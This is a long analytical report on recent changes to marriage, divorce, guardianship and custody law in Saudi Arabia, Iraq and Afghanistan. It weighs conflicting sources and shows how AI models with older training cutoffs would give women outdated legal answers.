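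A marriage contract without the guardian's offer is void under Article 32. Al-Ajlan explains that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, considered a guardian's involvement recommended but not essential, while the Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools considered it essential. The Saudi code follows the majority. A model that draws on general descriptions of Islamic marriage law could give a Saudi woman the Hanafi rule even if its knowledge were up to date. Al-Ajlan's article appeared in October 2025 and treats Article 13 as current law.

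The code probably changed custody more. *Women's rights and the new Personal Status Law in Saudi Arabia* (Polok and Abbasi, 2024) cites media reports that, a decade earlier, it was nearly impossible for mothers to regain custody of children over seven. Under Article 135, a child can choose between the parents at 15, and custody ends at 18. The earlier position is less certain because it rests on press accounts of what judges tended to do.

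Article 133 also lets a mother who leaves the marital home because of a dispute keep custody unless the child's interest requires otherwise. Human Rights Watch says that under the same article, a woman who leaves can lose her child. Both readings are fair because a judge decides what the child's interest requires, but a woman deciding whether to leave might act differently depending on which one an assistant gave her.

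Under Article 55, a wife loses her husband's financial support if, without a legitimate excuse, she refuses sex, refuses to move into the marital home or spend the night there, or refuses to travel with him. Article 42 obliges her to "reasonably obey" her husband, but Article 55 does not list disobedience in general as a ground for losing support. Human Rights Watch's statement that support depends on a wife's "obedience" is therefore broader than the text. Summaries also often omit protections in the code. A wife can refuse to move in, and still claim support, until her husband pays the dowry that is due and prepares a suitable home (Article 43). If he stops supporting her, she can claim arrears for at most two years before she files (Article 52).

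In the official translation of Article 90, a husband must document a divorce within 15 days of the date of the "irrevocable divorce". Human Rights Watch writes instead that the 15 days run from when he declares the divorce. A divorce usually becomes irrevocable only when the wife's waiting period ends, about three months after he declares it. The wife can also ask a court to establish the divorce.

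### The government's account and its critics

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called the code "a qualitative leap" in protecting human rights and empowering women. According to the Saudi press, the government argues that the code follows Sharia, draws on international practice, sets the age of marriage at 18, secures a wife's maintenance and makes judgments more consistent.

On the code's first anniversary, 8 March 2023, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International said that it had written discrimination into law. Human Rights Watch points out that a man can divorce his wife unilaterally, while she must either get his agreement, usually by compensating him, or persuade a court that she has grounds. It also criticises the father's default guardianship and the exception that lets a court authorise the marriage of a child who has reached puberty. It adds that the government did not publish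 the draft before adopting it, so the women who had campaigned for a code could not comment on it.

The government and its critics mostly agree on what the articles provide, but the government compares the code with the judicial discretion that came before it, while the critics compare it with equal rights under the treaties that Saudi Arabia has ratified. The government can point to a real change in custody rules. The critics are right that the code wrote down an existing requirement for a guardian's role in marriage. An assistant that says this requirement ended in 2022 would be wrong by either side's account.

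### The regulation of 2025 and guardians who block a marriage

The 2025 regulation adds a procedure for Article 20, which lets a court replace a guardian who blocks a marriage. According to STA Law Firm's *Legal overiew on Saudi Arabia's New Personal Status Law* (2025), the most detailed English account, Article 12 lets a woman ask for guardianship to pass to someone else even if no suitor is waiting. Earlier practice required a proposal, so she needed a suitor willing to wait through the court case. Article 13 allows the transfer to cover other women under the same guardian, and Article 15 lets a woman ask for a more suitable guardian.

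Article 14 still allows the guardian whom the court found unjust to conclude the marriage if the woman agrees. STA Law Firm finds this hard to reconcile with the rest. It could let a father back down without a public defeat, but it also gives relatives a reason to pressure the woman to agree.

Some summaries of the regulation are probably too broad. STA Law Firm and Equality Now's *Saudi Arabia's New Personal Status Law* (2025) describe Article 26 as preserving a wife's right to seek *faskh*, a judicial dissolution of the marriage, however long she delays. Saudi Gazette reports a narrower rule, under which a wife who delays keeps this right if her husband has a condition that prevents marital relations. The narrower version is more plausible because Article 104 of the code takes away the right to dissolution from a spouse who has shown satisfaction with such a condition, and the regulation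 would then clarify that waiting does not count as satisfaction. The Arabic text would settle the matter, and a woman with a different ground for divorce should not rely on the broad version.

The regulation also lets a mother keep custody of a child under two if she marries a man unrelated to the child. Without this rule, Article 126 of the code would disqualify her unless the child's interest required an exception.

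The latest relevant change came at the end of 2025, when Saudi Gazette's *Justice Ministry nods for new mechanism to validate marriage contracts* (2025) reported a procedure for marriages between Saudis and foreigners who had not obtained the required permit. If the Interior Ministry does not approve the marriage, the court must reject a claim to validate it, but can still hear claims about maintenance, divorce, inheritance or a child's parentage. The state issues this permit and the guardian is not involved, so the marriage row in the table does not change. Thomson Reuters' *Saudi Arabia Legal Developments* lists a new Enforcement Law among the changes of 2026, which should be checked when the table is updated because it could affect how courts collect maintenance or carry out custody orders.

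### How press wording misleads

When the 2025 regulation took effect, Al Amir's *Saudi Arabia's new family law* reported in Gulf News that the country had begun implementing "the new Personal Status Law", but then described a 41-article regulation. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Begin Implementation of Personal Status Law System* reported that the government had approved "the 41-article law" in March 2022, but the law of March 2022 has 252 articles. A model trained on these reports could date the start of the code to February 2025, and would then wrongly answer that no written code applied to a divorce case from 2023.

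Counting the articles or checking the decree number is a quick way to catch this error. Dates alone are less reliable. The law firm Etqan gives the code's date as 8/6/1443, which swaps the day and the month and moves the decree from March to January 2022.

Commentators also present old changes as new ones. Equality Now lists the court's power to override a guardian's unreasonable objection among the changes of February 2025, although Article 20 had provided for it since June 2022. In autumn 2026, Rainbo's web page *Women's Rights in Saudi Arabia* still said that women "can now" drive, travel and get a passport, seven years after the travel reform. It dated the travel rule to 2 August 2019, more than two weeks before the interior minister changed the regulations. It also stated that the 2019 reforms let women act as legal guardians of their children. Human Rights Watch reported at the time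 that a woman could count as "head of household" alongside her husband, and under the code the father is still the guardian. The page mixes these errors with accurate information, such as that a woman needs a male guardian to marry.

The most serious error is in another post by Etqan, which claims that a decree of 14 February 2023 removed the requirement for a guardian's approval. Article 13 contradicts this, as does Human Rights Watch's account of the law from three weeks after the supposed decree. A woman who believed the post could enter a marriage that a court would treat as void. A search engine could easily return the post because it is a law firm's page on exactly this question.

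### Written rules and practice

Guardians can still seek travel bans in court because the 2019 amendments removed the permission requirement without affirming a right to travel, as Human Rights Watch warned at the time. They can also act against a woman who has left home. In March 2023, almost two years after the reported change on living alone, Human Rights Watch wrote that men could still bring cases against wives, daughters and other female relatives for "disobedience". Such cases had previously led to arrest, forcible return to the guardian's home or imprisonment. Some Saudi law firms say that women can now hire a lawyer and contest a case within 30 days, but this helps only women who can afford one. The 2021 change may have been narrower than the newspapers reported, or courts and police may not have followed it. Either way, an assistant that tells a woman only that she is free to live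 alone fails to warn her that a guardian may still take legal action against her.

Courts may also give a written right less effect than its wording suggests. Human Rights Watch has documented judges who accepted a guardian's view that a suitor was unsuitable and refused the woman's application to marry. It doesn't date these cases, so some may predate the code, and they don't show how often judges have done this under Article 20. Two women formerly married to Saudi men told the group that courts had refused their printed text messages or voice recordings as evidence in divorce cases. The 2025 regulation may have made harm slightly easier to prove. According to STA Law Firm, Article 27 admits testimony from the couple's community as evidence of harm, though neighbours may not know what happens inside a home.

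Some guardianship requirements are not written in any article of law, so there is no legal text to date. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that some hospitals required a guardian's approval for surgery related to reproductive health, and that shelters required it before a woman could leave. In 2023 it reported that women still needed a guardian's permission to leave prison, even after completing their sentences. A table built only from statutes will miss these practices. They need separate entries that give the date of the report instead of a date of effect, because nobody will publish a repeal when the practice stops.

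### Three cutoffs and the woman of 23

Suppose the 23-year-old woman asks about her passport and also whether she can leave the country, rent a flat on her own, and marry a man her father has turned down. Suppose also, generously, that a model recalls the law perfectly up to its cutoff.

The model's knowledge ends in 2018. Its answer that she needs her father's permission for the passport and the journey has been wrong on both counts since August 2019. Its warning that a court could hand her back to her father if she moves out may be out of date, depending on what happened in 2021. Its answer that she cannot marry without a guardian is still correct, but its claim that Saudi Arabia has no written family code is no longer true.

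A model with knowledge ending in 2020 gets the passport and the journey right. Its answer about the flat has the same problem as before, and its answers still describe judges as deciding family cases without a code. If she relied on it, she would go to court over her marriage without knowing that Article 20 gives her a ground to cite against her father.

If the model's knowledge ends in 2023, it can cite Article 20 and may have learned of the reported change on living alone, though it would probably state that change with more confidence than the newspaper reports justify. Its answer on marriage would still get the procedure wrong by saying she needs a suitor before she can ask a court to replace her father as guardian. She has one, so the error doesn't affect her. But if she has an unmarried sister whose father sends every suitor away, the same answer would lead the sister to wait for another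 proposal, although she has been able to apply without one since February 2025.

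## Finding which code governs an Iraqi marriage since 2025

Anyone answering a question about an Iraqi marriage must first establish which code governs it. The rule and the date are enough to answer most questions about Saudi law, but in Iraq the date no longer settles the answer. Two women in Baghdad who married on the same day in 2016 may now have different rights over their children, because one husband has asked a court to apply the Ja'fari school, the main school of Shia law, and the other has not.

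### The law of 1959, the amendment and the code

Personal Status Law No. 188 of 1959 covers Iraqi Muslims of every school. Kamel (2026), in *Legal reading on the legal nature of the Sharia Code No. (1)*, traces most of its rules to Sunni law and some to Ja'fari law. The 1959 law is still in force and governs any marriage for which nobody has chosen a different code.

Law No. 1 of 2025 amended Iraq's Personal Status Law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iraq: Personal Status Law Amendment Sets Back Women's Rights* (2025), parliament passed the amendment on 21 January 2025, in a single vote that also covered an amnesty law and a law on returning property. Several members challenged the vote. The Federal Supreme Court suspended all three laws on 4 February and lifted the suspension on 11 February, so a news story about the suspension was out of date within a week. The president ratified the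 amendment on 13 February. It took effect on 17 February, with its publication in issue 4814 of the Official Gazette of Iraq (2025).

The amendment let Muslims choose Ja'fari rulings and gave the Shia Endowment, a state religious body, four months to write those rulings down. Parliament approved the resulting code on 27 August 2025. The Media Line (2025) reported that the Federal Court upheld the voting procedure four days later. Issue 4843 of the official gazette shows that the president signed the decision approving the code on 30 September and that it took effect on publication, on 6 October 2025, although most accounts date the code to August.

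For nearly eight months, then, Iraqis could choose Ja'fari law but had no Ja'fari code. Courts applied Ja'fari law anyway. The New Region's *Iraq starts implementing amended Personal Status Law in marriage contracts* (2025) reported that a Basra court approved the first Ja'fari divorce on 25 March. An assistant that cites the code's articles for a divorce from that spring is wrong, because the code did not yet exist.

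A search for "Law No. 1 of 2025" can return either the amendment or the code. The number belongs to the amendment, and the gazette calls the code an annex to the amendment, but some Iraqi authors use the number for the code.

### Where the two codes differ

The custody entries below come from Hassan (2026), *Custody Provisions in the Iraqi Personal Status Law No. 188 of 1959*. The code's marriage rules come from the gazette, and the 1959 law's marriage rules come from Human Rights Watch.

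| Question | Law of 1959 | Ja'fari code |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage age | 18, or 15 with a judge's permission | No age in the conditions for a contract; whoever concludes it must be past puberty (Article 2) |
| Second wife | Only with a judge's permission, sufficient means and a "legitimate interest" (Article 3) | Up to four wives (Article 42) |
| Custody after divorce | Mother until the child is 10; a court may extend this to 15 (Article 57) | Mother until the child is 7, then father (Article 81) |
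| Mother remarries | Custody does not lapse; the court looks at the child's interest | She loses custody for good (Article 83) |
| Child chooses where to live | At 15 | When custody ends (Article 88), which a 2026 ruling puts at 18 |
| Payment to a divorced mother for the child's care | She can claim it | None |

The marriage age is less clear than the table suggests. The Ja'fari school puts puberty at nine lunar years for girls, and Human Rights Watch's *Marriage Without Safeguards* warns that the code could allow marriage at nine or ten. But the amendment required the code to respect the age limit of the 1959 law. Iraqi lawyers disagree about the code's legal rank, which determines which text prevails. Kamel reports one view that the code is a new law for those who choose it, because one of its articles sets aside conflicting texts. Even on this view, Article 8 of the 1959 law, on marriage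 age, still applies. But Kamel thinks the code ranks below the 1959 law and is valid only where the two do not conflict.

Both views keep the old age limit, so a court should not authorise the marriage of a girl under 15. The limit does not protect girls who marry outside court. Human Rights Watch says the amendment legalised marriages conducted by religious leaders. It cites a 2021 UN estimate that a third of Iraqi marriages were unregistered and that 22% of those involved girls under 14.

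Polygamy also raises the question of which law prevails. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2025 that the amendment kept the requirement for a judge's permission, but the code's conditions for a marriage contract do not include it. Article 9 of the code lets a bride stipulate that her husband will not take another wife "even if the law permits him", which could refer to the 1959 rule. If he breaks the promise, he commits a sin, but the second marriage is valid.

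Human Rights Watch's *Iraq: New Personal Status Code Makes Women Second Class* (2025) reports that a husband can divorce his wife without telling her, and that the divorce is valid even if he had promised not to divorce her without her agreement. A wife who wants a judge to end the marriage must show abandonment, failure to support her or repeated physical abuse, and a religious authority can overrule the judge (Articles 70 to 74).

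Article 8 of the code, which Human Rights Watch does not mention, offers a wife another way to leave the marriage. A bride can stipulate that she may divorce herself as her husband's agent, either at any time or in named cases such as drug addiction. If the marriage contract includes this power, he cannot revoke it. This helps a woman who negotiates her contract with the code in mind, but a woman who married in 2016 and whose husband now moves the marriage to the code is unlikely to have asked for the power.

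Article 13 of the code also requires a woman to have the consent of her father or paternal grandfather, as well as giving her own, if she has never married or if her previous marriage ended before consummation. Other widows and divorcees do not need a guardian's consent, and neither do adult men of sound judgment. Under Article 15, the guardians' consent is not required if they block a suitable match against the woman's interest, decline to be involved, lose their capacity or cannot be reached when she urgently needs to marry. If her father and grandfather favour different men and she accepts both, the grandfather's choice prevails.

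English-language accounts are least reliable on inheritance. Human Rights Watch writes that a Sunni daughter will inherit land while her Shia neighbour will not. Classical Ja'fari law restricts a widow's claim to land, but daughters inherit it. Human Rights Watch may have confused widows with daughters, so an assistant should read the code's inheritance articles before repeating the example.

Lawyers also disagree about how strictly courts must apply the custody ages. Human Rights Watch says custody transfers automatically to the father when the child turns seven, regardless of the child's interests. Hassan argues that Article 86 gives the judge wide discretion and that the child's interest comes first, but her conclusion describes the code's rules on the length of custody as restrictive. As she quotes it, Article 86 requires a custodian to be sane, trustworthy with the child's safety and,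 for a Muslim child, Muslim. That could let a judge refuse an unfit father, but it is weaker support for leaving an eight-year-old with the mother when the father is fit.

Article 88 of the code ends custody when the child has reached puberty and has mature judgment, but courts had given contradictory decisions about when that was. The 2026 ruling in the table, the Court of Cassation's decision No. 93, set the age at 18 for boys and girls. A girl of 15 can therefore choose to live with her mother under the 1959 law, but under the code she must wait until she is 18.

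### Who may choose, and for whom

Reports disagree on who may opt for Ja'fari law. EUAA's *Amendment on Personal Status Law*, from the European Union's asylum agency, states that only Shia couples have the option, and International IDEA's *Iraq* (2025) also describes it as a choice for Shia Iraqis. Parliament said the same in a statement after the vote. But the article-by-article summary in the Library of Congress' *Iraq* (2025) says every legally competent adult Iraqi Muslim has this right, without mentioning sect. Kamel, citing the official statement of reasons for the law, writes that Sunnis may opt in too.

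If the Library of Congress describes the article correctly, the article outranks a parliamentary statement. The reports would then be right that the code does not apply to Sunnis by default, but wrong that it cannot apply to them. This matters most in mixed marriages, because a Sunni woman with a Shia husband cannot be sure that her own sect keeps her under the 1959 law.

Whether the choice is final depends on when the couple married. Human Rights Watch and EUAA say that a couple cannot change it later. But Shafaq News' *New Jaafari Code fuels deep division in Iraq* (2025) quotes Arif al-Hamami, a member of parliament's legal committee, as saying that people who married under the old law may ask to transfer to the code, including for custody. Both can be true if the bar applies to couples who made the choice at marriage, since those who married before February 2025 had no choice to make.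 None of these accounts describes a way to return from the code to the 1959 law.

If a marriage was registered before the amendment, a husband does not appear to need his wife's consent to place it under the Ja'fari code. According to the Library of Congress, either spouse may request the change, and the court must then follow Ja'fari rulings, though the custody and divorce rules give a wife little reason to ask for it.

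Human Rights Watch adds that he can do this without her knowledge. Its main evidence is the case of Ghazal H., who divorced a violent husband in December 2015. On 11 September 2025 she received a summons because he had sued to apply Ja'fari law to their marriage contract and to end her guardianship of their ten-year-old son. He filed without telling her, but the court notified her, so she could at least prepare for a hearing. The summons came almost four weeks before the code took effect, so the suit must have relied on the amendment. Human Rights Watch does not report a ruling. EUAA's *Divorce and child custody* (2026) notes similar accounts from other women but found nothing to corroborate them.

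The rule is less clear when the spouses disagree in court. The Library of Congress says that in a divorce the husband's choice prevails. Human Rights Watch says that this rule was in an earlier draft, and that under the final text a judge decides according to the interests of both. The Library's page dates from three days before the gazette published the law. It also says that under the 1959 law a mother loses custody when the child turns seven, whereas Hassan gives the age as ten. For these reasons, it is better to prefer Human Rights Watch on this point and to be careful with the Library's other details. The wording in issue 4814 is decisive, and an assistant without it should tell the user that accounts conflict.

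### The constitutional case and its critics

Supporters rely on Article 41 of the 2005 constitution, which lets Iraqis follow their own religion, sect, belief or choice in personal status. Al-Asadi (2025), in *Amendment of the Personal Status Law*, a paper from a Baghdad think tank, presents the amendment as fulfilling a promise that politicians had postponed since the constitution was drafted. Shafaq News quotes the Shia cleric Noor al-Saadi as saying that changes made under the former regime favoured one party too heavily, that the custody rules put fathers at a disadvantage, and that critics misrepresent a code that nobody has to use.

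Opponents respond by citing Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law without discrimination by sex or sect. In *Structural violence in the Personal Status Law Amendment Law No. (1)*, Abu and Omar (2026) cite the argument that equality is a basic constitutional principle and should prevail over Article 41, which regulates a particular subject. They also object that the amendment's backers spoke for all Shia Iraqis, although some oppose it. Nadia Mahmood, a co-founder of the AMAN Women's Alliance, told Human Rights Watch that the code treats women as accessories to men, and her group wants parliament to cancel it. Other Iraqi activists told Shafaq News that it threatens mothers' custody and could permit child marriage.

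The first draft of the amendment would have allowed girls to marry at nine. Human Rights Watch credits a campaign by women's groups with the age limit in the final version.

The supporters' argument is strongest for couples who choose the code together at their wedding, and much weaker for older marriages, where one spouse can make a choice that binds the other. A Shia woman who married under the 1959 law and wants to stay under it could also cite Article 41.

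### What to ask a mother in Baghdad

Suppose a woman in Baghdad asks an assistant who keeps her children after a divorce. The assistant needs the following facts before it can give a definite answer:

1. **Where a court would hear the case.** The Kurdistan Region has amended the 1959 law separately, and Abu and Omar, of the University of Duhok, describe Law No. 1 as a law of federal Iraq. This suggests that the amendment may not apply in the Region but does not establish it, so a mother in Erbil needs a local check.
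2. **The religion and school of both spouses.** EUAA reports that non-Muslim communities remain under the 1959 law.
3. **When they married, whether a court registered the contract, and which code it names.** A contract from before 17 February 2025 will not name one.
4. **Whether either spouse has since asked a court to apply Ja'fari law.** She may not know, so the assistant should also ask whether she has received a summons.
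5. **Whether they are already divorced, and whether a court has ruled on custody.**
6. **Each child's date of birth.**
7. **Whether she has remarried or plans to.**

A system that searches for documents needs the same facts, so that it can filter them by code and community.

Suppose she and her ex-husband are both Shia, registered their marriage in Baghdad in 2016 and divorced in 2024. She has a son of eight and a daughter of five, has not remarried, and has received no summons. The 1959 law then governs, and both children can stay with her until they are ten, or up to 15 if a court extends this. The assistant should add that her ex-husband may be able to ask for Ja'fari law. If a court agreed, he could claim the son now and the daughter in two years, and she would lose custody of the daughter sooner if she remarried.

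A model with knowledge ending in 2024 would probably give the ages of 10 and 15. That answer is right for her today, but it leaves out the request her ex-husband could make, and it would be wrong for a neighbour whose husband has already made that request. She might also sign a new marriage contract without knowing what she could lose by doing so.

Training data that ends in May 2025 includes the amendment but not the code, and reporting from that spring supports two conflicting answers. Human Rights Watch wrote in March that campaigners had managed to retain provisions on child custody, which could lead a model to answer that nothing had changed. It also wrote in the same report that under the Ja'fari school children would stay with their mother for only two years. A model that relied on this would answer that a divorced mother could already lose her five-year-old. The code later set the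 age at seven, so both answers are wrong about what would happen if her ex-husband went to court.

By 2026 a model can know the code but may present it as the law of Iraq. Much of the recent English coverage is about fathers taking custody when a child turns seven, and it mentions the 1959 law mainly as the one being replaced. Such a model could tell this mother that her son already belongs with his father, although nobody has asked a court to apply the code to her marriage, and she might hand him over without a court order. A later training cutoff would not prevent this error, because only she or the court can say whether her ex-husband has filed a request.

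## Tracking Taliban decrees on marriage and separation

In Afghanistan it is difficult to find out which texts the courts treat as law, whereas in Iraq the difficulty is finding out which of two codes governs a marriage. The Taliban took power in August 2021, and few states recognise their government, which United Nations bodies call the "de facto authorities". The government makes rules through decrees of its supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, Supreme Court circulars, codes in an official gazette, and inspectors' spoken instructions.

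Many web pages still present the former republic's statutes as current Afghan law. Musawah's *Afghanistan Overview Table 2022* (2022), part of a project that maps Muslim family laws, states in the present tense that the 2004 Constitution guarantees men and women equal rights. The Taliban had suspended that constitution in September 2021, so a model or search engine that relied on the year in the title would wrongly treat the statement as current.

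### Law on paper and rules in force

A judge in Herat will not apply the republic's civil code, and a woman in Afghanistan needs to know the rules that her court and local officials enforce, whatever their legitimacy. A lawyer abroad may still have reasons to treat the code as Afghan law, since few states recognise the government that suspended it. As in Iraq, an assistant therefore has to ask where a court would hear the case.

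Phillips and Mirzada, in *The Doors to Separation Are Closed for Women*, describe how the old divorce rules went out of use. The 1977 Civil Code let a court grant a woman *tafriq*, or judicial separation, for harm, abandonment, lack of maintenance or a husband's illness. Its drafters took these grounds from the Maliki school because the Hanafi school, which most Afghans follow, allows a wife very few. Phillips and Mirzada infer that the code lost force along with the constitution in September 2021. The Supreme Court did not make this explicit for divorce until September 2022, so a record of when the code was in force should give both dates.

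Women previously had a limited route to separation through the courts. Courts granted 6,648 claims of *tafriq* between 2015 and 2017, but many judges preferred custom or uncodified Hanafi law to the code, and some courts jailed women for running away from violent husbands.

Afghanistan's gazette is a less reliable guide to dates than Saudi Arabia's or Iraq's. According to UN Women (2026), Akhundzada signed Decree No. 12, on criminal rules for the courts, on 5 January 2026. The Supreme Court sent it to all courts three days later, and the first reported sentence under it followed on 10 February. The UN mission's *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (UNAMA, 2026) lists what appears to be the same text among the laws that the justice ministry announced in the gazette between 28 April and 10 June. Dating the decree from the gazette would therefore put its start at least eleven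 weeks after that first sentence.

Women learn of some rules only through officials. The Taliban require a woman outside her home to be accompanied by a *mahram*, her husband or a male relative too close for her to marry. In May 2026, UNAMA recorded inspectors telling shopkeepers in Kandahar not to sell to women without one, and telling a clinic in Uruzgan not to treat them. An entry for such an instruction uses the date of the report, as with unwritten practices in Saudi Arabia. It also needs the place, because an instruction given in Kandahar may not apply in Kabul. These instructions may become harder to trace, because Akhundzada banned officials from using smartphones in June and several stopped posting announcements on social media.

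There seems to be no agreed list of the rules. Amnesty International's *Afghanistan* (2026) cites more than 470 decrees, directives and orders since August 2021, while Mehran (2026), in *UN Security Council Briefing on Afghanistan*, counts more than 230 decrees. The difference may come from what each count includes, but it means no amendment record for Afghanistan should be described as complete.

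### The main instruments since August 2021

In a May statement, UNAMA (2026) confirms the December 2021 decree, and UN Women gives the date of the 2024 morality law. The entries on court circulars come from Phillips and Mirzada, and those on the 2009 violence law and the November 2022 order come from Amnesty International.

| Date | Instrument | Effect on women | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
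| 1977 | Civil Code | Marriage from 16 for girls; judicial separation on four grounds | Suspended |
| 2009 | Law on Elimination of Violence Against Women | Made marriage of girls under 15 a crime | Dismantled |
| December 2021 | Special Decree on Women's Rights | Recognises a woman's consent to marriage and her right to inherit | The government still relies on it; later decrees weaken it |
| 23 May 2022 | Supreme Court Circular 15 | Lets Taliban judges review the republic's rulings, including divorces | Circular 30 now covers separations |
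| September 2022 | Circular 19 | New separation claims must rest on Hanafi law | Decree No. 18 now codifies the grounds |
| November 2022 | Supreme leader's order | Full application of Sharia | No reported repeal |
| January 2024 | Circular 30 | Upholds the republic's separations if they fit any of the four Sunni schools | No reported repeal |
| 21 August 2024 | Law on the Propagation of Virtue and Prevention of Vice | Codifies morality rules that inspectors enforce | In force |
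| January 2026 | Decree No. 12 | Punishes wives who repeatedly leave home without permission | In force |
| 14 May 2026 (gazette) | Decree No. 18 | Sets the grounds for judicial separation | In force |

A model can be out of date about the Taliban's own rules as well as the republic's. Suppose a woman who divorced in 2018 asks whether her former husband can undo the divorce. Reports from 2022 and 2023 would lead a model to answer that a Taliban court can reopen it. Circular 30 has protected most such divorces since January 2024, but it leaves room for challenges on procedure. An Uruzgan court revoked the divorce of a woman whose family had married her off at seven, and a Supreme Court spokesman defended the ruling because the husband had been absent when the earlier court decided. Five lawyers whom Phillips and Mirzada interviewed knew of no overturned divorces, so the risk may be rare. (A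 search for the rule can also go wrong because the Supreme Court issued another Circular 15, on a different matter, in October 2024.)

### Finding Decree No. 18

English sources give the decree at least four titles. UNAMA calls it the "Code on Judicial Separation of Spouses", while UN Women's *Gender Alert — Decree No. 18* (2026) calls it the "Code of Principles on Separation of Spouses". Arab News' *Why UN child-rights advocates are alarmed by Afghanistan's new marriage rules* (2026) uses "Principles of Separation Between Spouses". The Afghanistan Analysts Network (AAN), a research group, omits the word "judicial" in *AAN's unofficial translation of Decree 18* (2026), translated by the Islamic scholar John Butt.

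Sources also give different dates. AAN reports that Akhundzada ratified the code on 24 January 2026, UNAMA dates the decree 8 April, and Arab News places its adoption in May. These dates may refer to different steps, but the gap between January and April has no clear explanation. All the UN bodies agree that the justice ministry published it on 14 May. The safest search term is the decree's number combined with that date.

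### The grounds for separation and the husband's consent

A husband can divorce his wife by *talaq*, a declaration that needs no grounds or court, but a wife needs either his agreement or a judge. Before the decree, according to Phillips and Mirzada, courts recognised only two grounds on which she could ask a judge to end the marriage: her husband was incurably ill, which included impotence, or he had abandoned her and 120 years had passed since his birth.

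The decree's 31 articles list twelve grounds for separation, all from Hanafi law, including a husband's renunciation of Islam. Lawyers who spoke to AAN picked out only four that might help a woman: her husband's wrongful conduct, his disappearance, incompatibility between the spouses, and the right to reject a childhood marriage at puberty. They thought none of the four straightforward.

A wife may petition the court on the ground of wrongful conduct if her husband is unjust or withholds support. But Zan Times' *The brutal reality of the Taliban's new marriage law* (2026) quotes the same article of the law as barring judges and arbiters from granting a divorce at her request without his consent. She can therefore prove her case and still remain married. An assistant that lists the twelve grounds without this condition would mislead her about her chances.

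Her other option is *khul*, in which she pays her husband to agree to a separation. Article 18 sets no upper limit on the price. One family that Zan Times interviewed paid 250,000 afghanis (about £2,900), and the father sold his car and two cows to raise the money. A court told another woman, Habiba, to go back to a husband who beat her or pay him 1.6 million afghanis.

UNAMA summarises Article 3, on guardianship, as making a woman's marriage depend on her guardian's permission, but the text UNAMA quotes covers only marriage to a man who is "not compatible", roughly one of unsuitable standing. On that wording, an adult woman may be able to marry a compatible man without permission, which would fit the Hanafi view of guardianship and differ from the Saudi rule. Relying on this would still be risky, since her family could dispute the man's compatibility in court.

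### Silence and marriages contracted for children

The decree sets no minimum age for marriage. Under Articles 5 and 6, a contract that an uncle or brother makes for a child is valid if the spouse is compatible and the dower is customary. On reaching puberty, the child may ask a court to annul it. A girl who is a virgin loses this right if she stays silent at that point, even if she doesn't know the rule. A boy, or a girl who is not a virgin, loses it only by words or conduct that show consent.

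If her father or paternal grandfather arranged the marriage, she has a weaker right. UNAMA reads Article 8 as allowing annulment only if she shows that her guardian failed to act "with due care and compassion". Michigan Public's *UN gravely concerned by an Afghan Taliban law* (2026), an Associated Press report, instead applies the test to her husband, describing a girl whose husband has not treated her kindly or "is well-known for his bad choices". The UN reading is more plausible, because Hanafi jurists use almost the same phrase for a father known for choosing badly for his children. If the UN reading is correct, evidence of her husband's cruelty would not prove what Article 8 requires.

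News reports also differ on whether the girl needs witnesses. RFE/RL's *When Silence Means Yes* (2026) reports that a court must accept the husband's word if she has none. The Associated Press adds that she needs no witnesses if she makes her request before a judge. This exception could decide her case, and an assistant that relied only on the first report would omit it.

### The UN, Amnesty and the Taliban government

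UNAMA concludes that the decree implies child marriage is permitted, and that treating silence as consent undermines free and full consent. Ferguson (2026), in *UN Women Afghanistan statement on Decree No. 18*, contrasts the decree with the republic's laws, which set a minimum age and made forced and child marriage crimes. She adds that a husband can in some cases defeat his wife's claim by making a statement or withholding consent. Amnesty International goes further, arguing that the code eliminates "any notion of consent". That overstates the text, which gives some girls a right to refuse at puberty, though few are likely to be able to use it.

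The government replies that the decree follows Islamic law and that people who oppose Islam deserve no attention. Its spokesman, Zabihullah Mujahid, told state television that Akhundzada had already banned the forced marriage of girls, and that courts and the morality ministry had investigated thousands of cases in the past year. He also defended the right of fathers and grandfathers to decide on a child's marriage and said a girl can object in court before married life begins.

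The ban and the code are compatible if silence counts as consent, and Imdad (2026) identifies this as the real dispute. The number of investigations doesn't settle it, because it doesn't show how many girls got out of a marriage or whether officials consider a girl who stayed silent to have been forced. Dawn's *Taliban's new marriage separation decree draws UN criticism* (2026) reports that the justice ministry did not answer when reporters asked whether a child must live with the spouse. An assistant can report the government's position, but it should not tell a 14-year-old girl that the ban will protect her.

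### A wife whose husband is abroad

Suppose a woman in Herat writes that her husband left for Iran four years ago. He sends no money, occasionally answers the phone, and refuses to divorce her. She lives with his parents and asks how to obtain a divorce.

A model that relies on republic-era law would tell her to petition the family court, because her husband has been away for more than three years and doesn't support her. It might add that the court will summon him through the newspapers and grant the separation if he does not appear, which a Herat lawyer described to Phillips and Mirzada as the practice before 2021. A web search may not correct the answer. IWPR's *Islamic Ruling to Help War Widows*, an old news report, still says that a wife can apply to court after four years. That period was for having a missing man declared dead, so a model could also confuse two procedures, neither of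 which is available to her now.

The decree expressly prevents courts from ordering a separation when a man has abandoned his wife. *Afghan Women Left in Limbo* (2026), by Kate Clark and the AAN team, concludes that the decree effectively protects husbands who live abroad, pay nothing and refuse a divorce. One such husband told his wife he would come back if he felt like it and that she had to wait.

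The woman in Herat can reach her husband by phone, so a court is unlikely to treat him as missing. Even if it did, this would help her little, because Article 15(2) makes a missing man's wife wait until "the people of his generation have all passed away". UNAMA describes this as the rule for missing husbands, while Imdad ties it to men who disappear in war, so the wait in other cases needs checking against the text. Imdad adds that if the man returns after his wife has remarried, he may keep her or divorce her.

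The republic-era answer could put her in danger at each step. She might move to her father's house to prepare her case. Under Article 34 of Decree No. 12, a wife who repeatedly leaves home without her husband's permission or a Sharia reason faces three months in prison, and so do relatives who obstruct her return. Mujahid has said women may leave to escape violence, but UN Women points out that the decree contains no such exception, and this woman has not mentioned violence. She would also need a *mahram* to enter the court.

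At the hearing, the judge could return her to her husband's family or send her to prison. Zan Times reports that in late 2025 a judge handed a woman named Fatima back to her husband's family while Taliban soldiers pointed weapons at her parents. Her in-laws have since beaten her and threatened to have her parents arrested if they try again. Rukhshana Media's *Taliban judge jails mother with baby after she asks to divorce* (2026) reports that a judge imprisoned a woman who had gone to court to escape a violent husband. These cases don't show how often judges act this way, but they justify warning her before she files anything.

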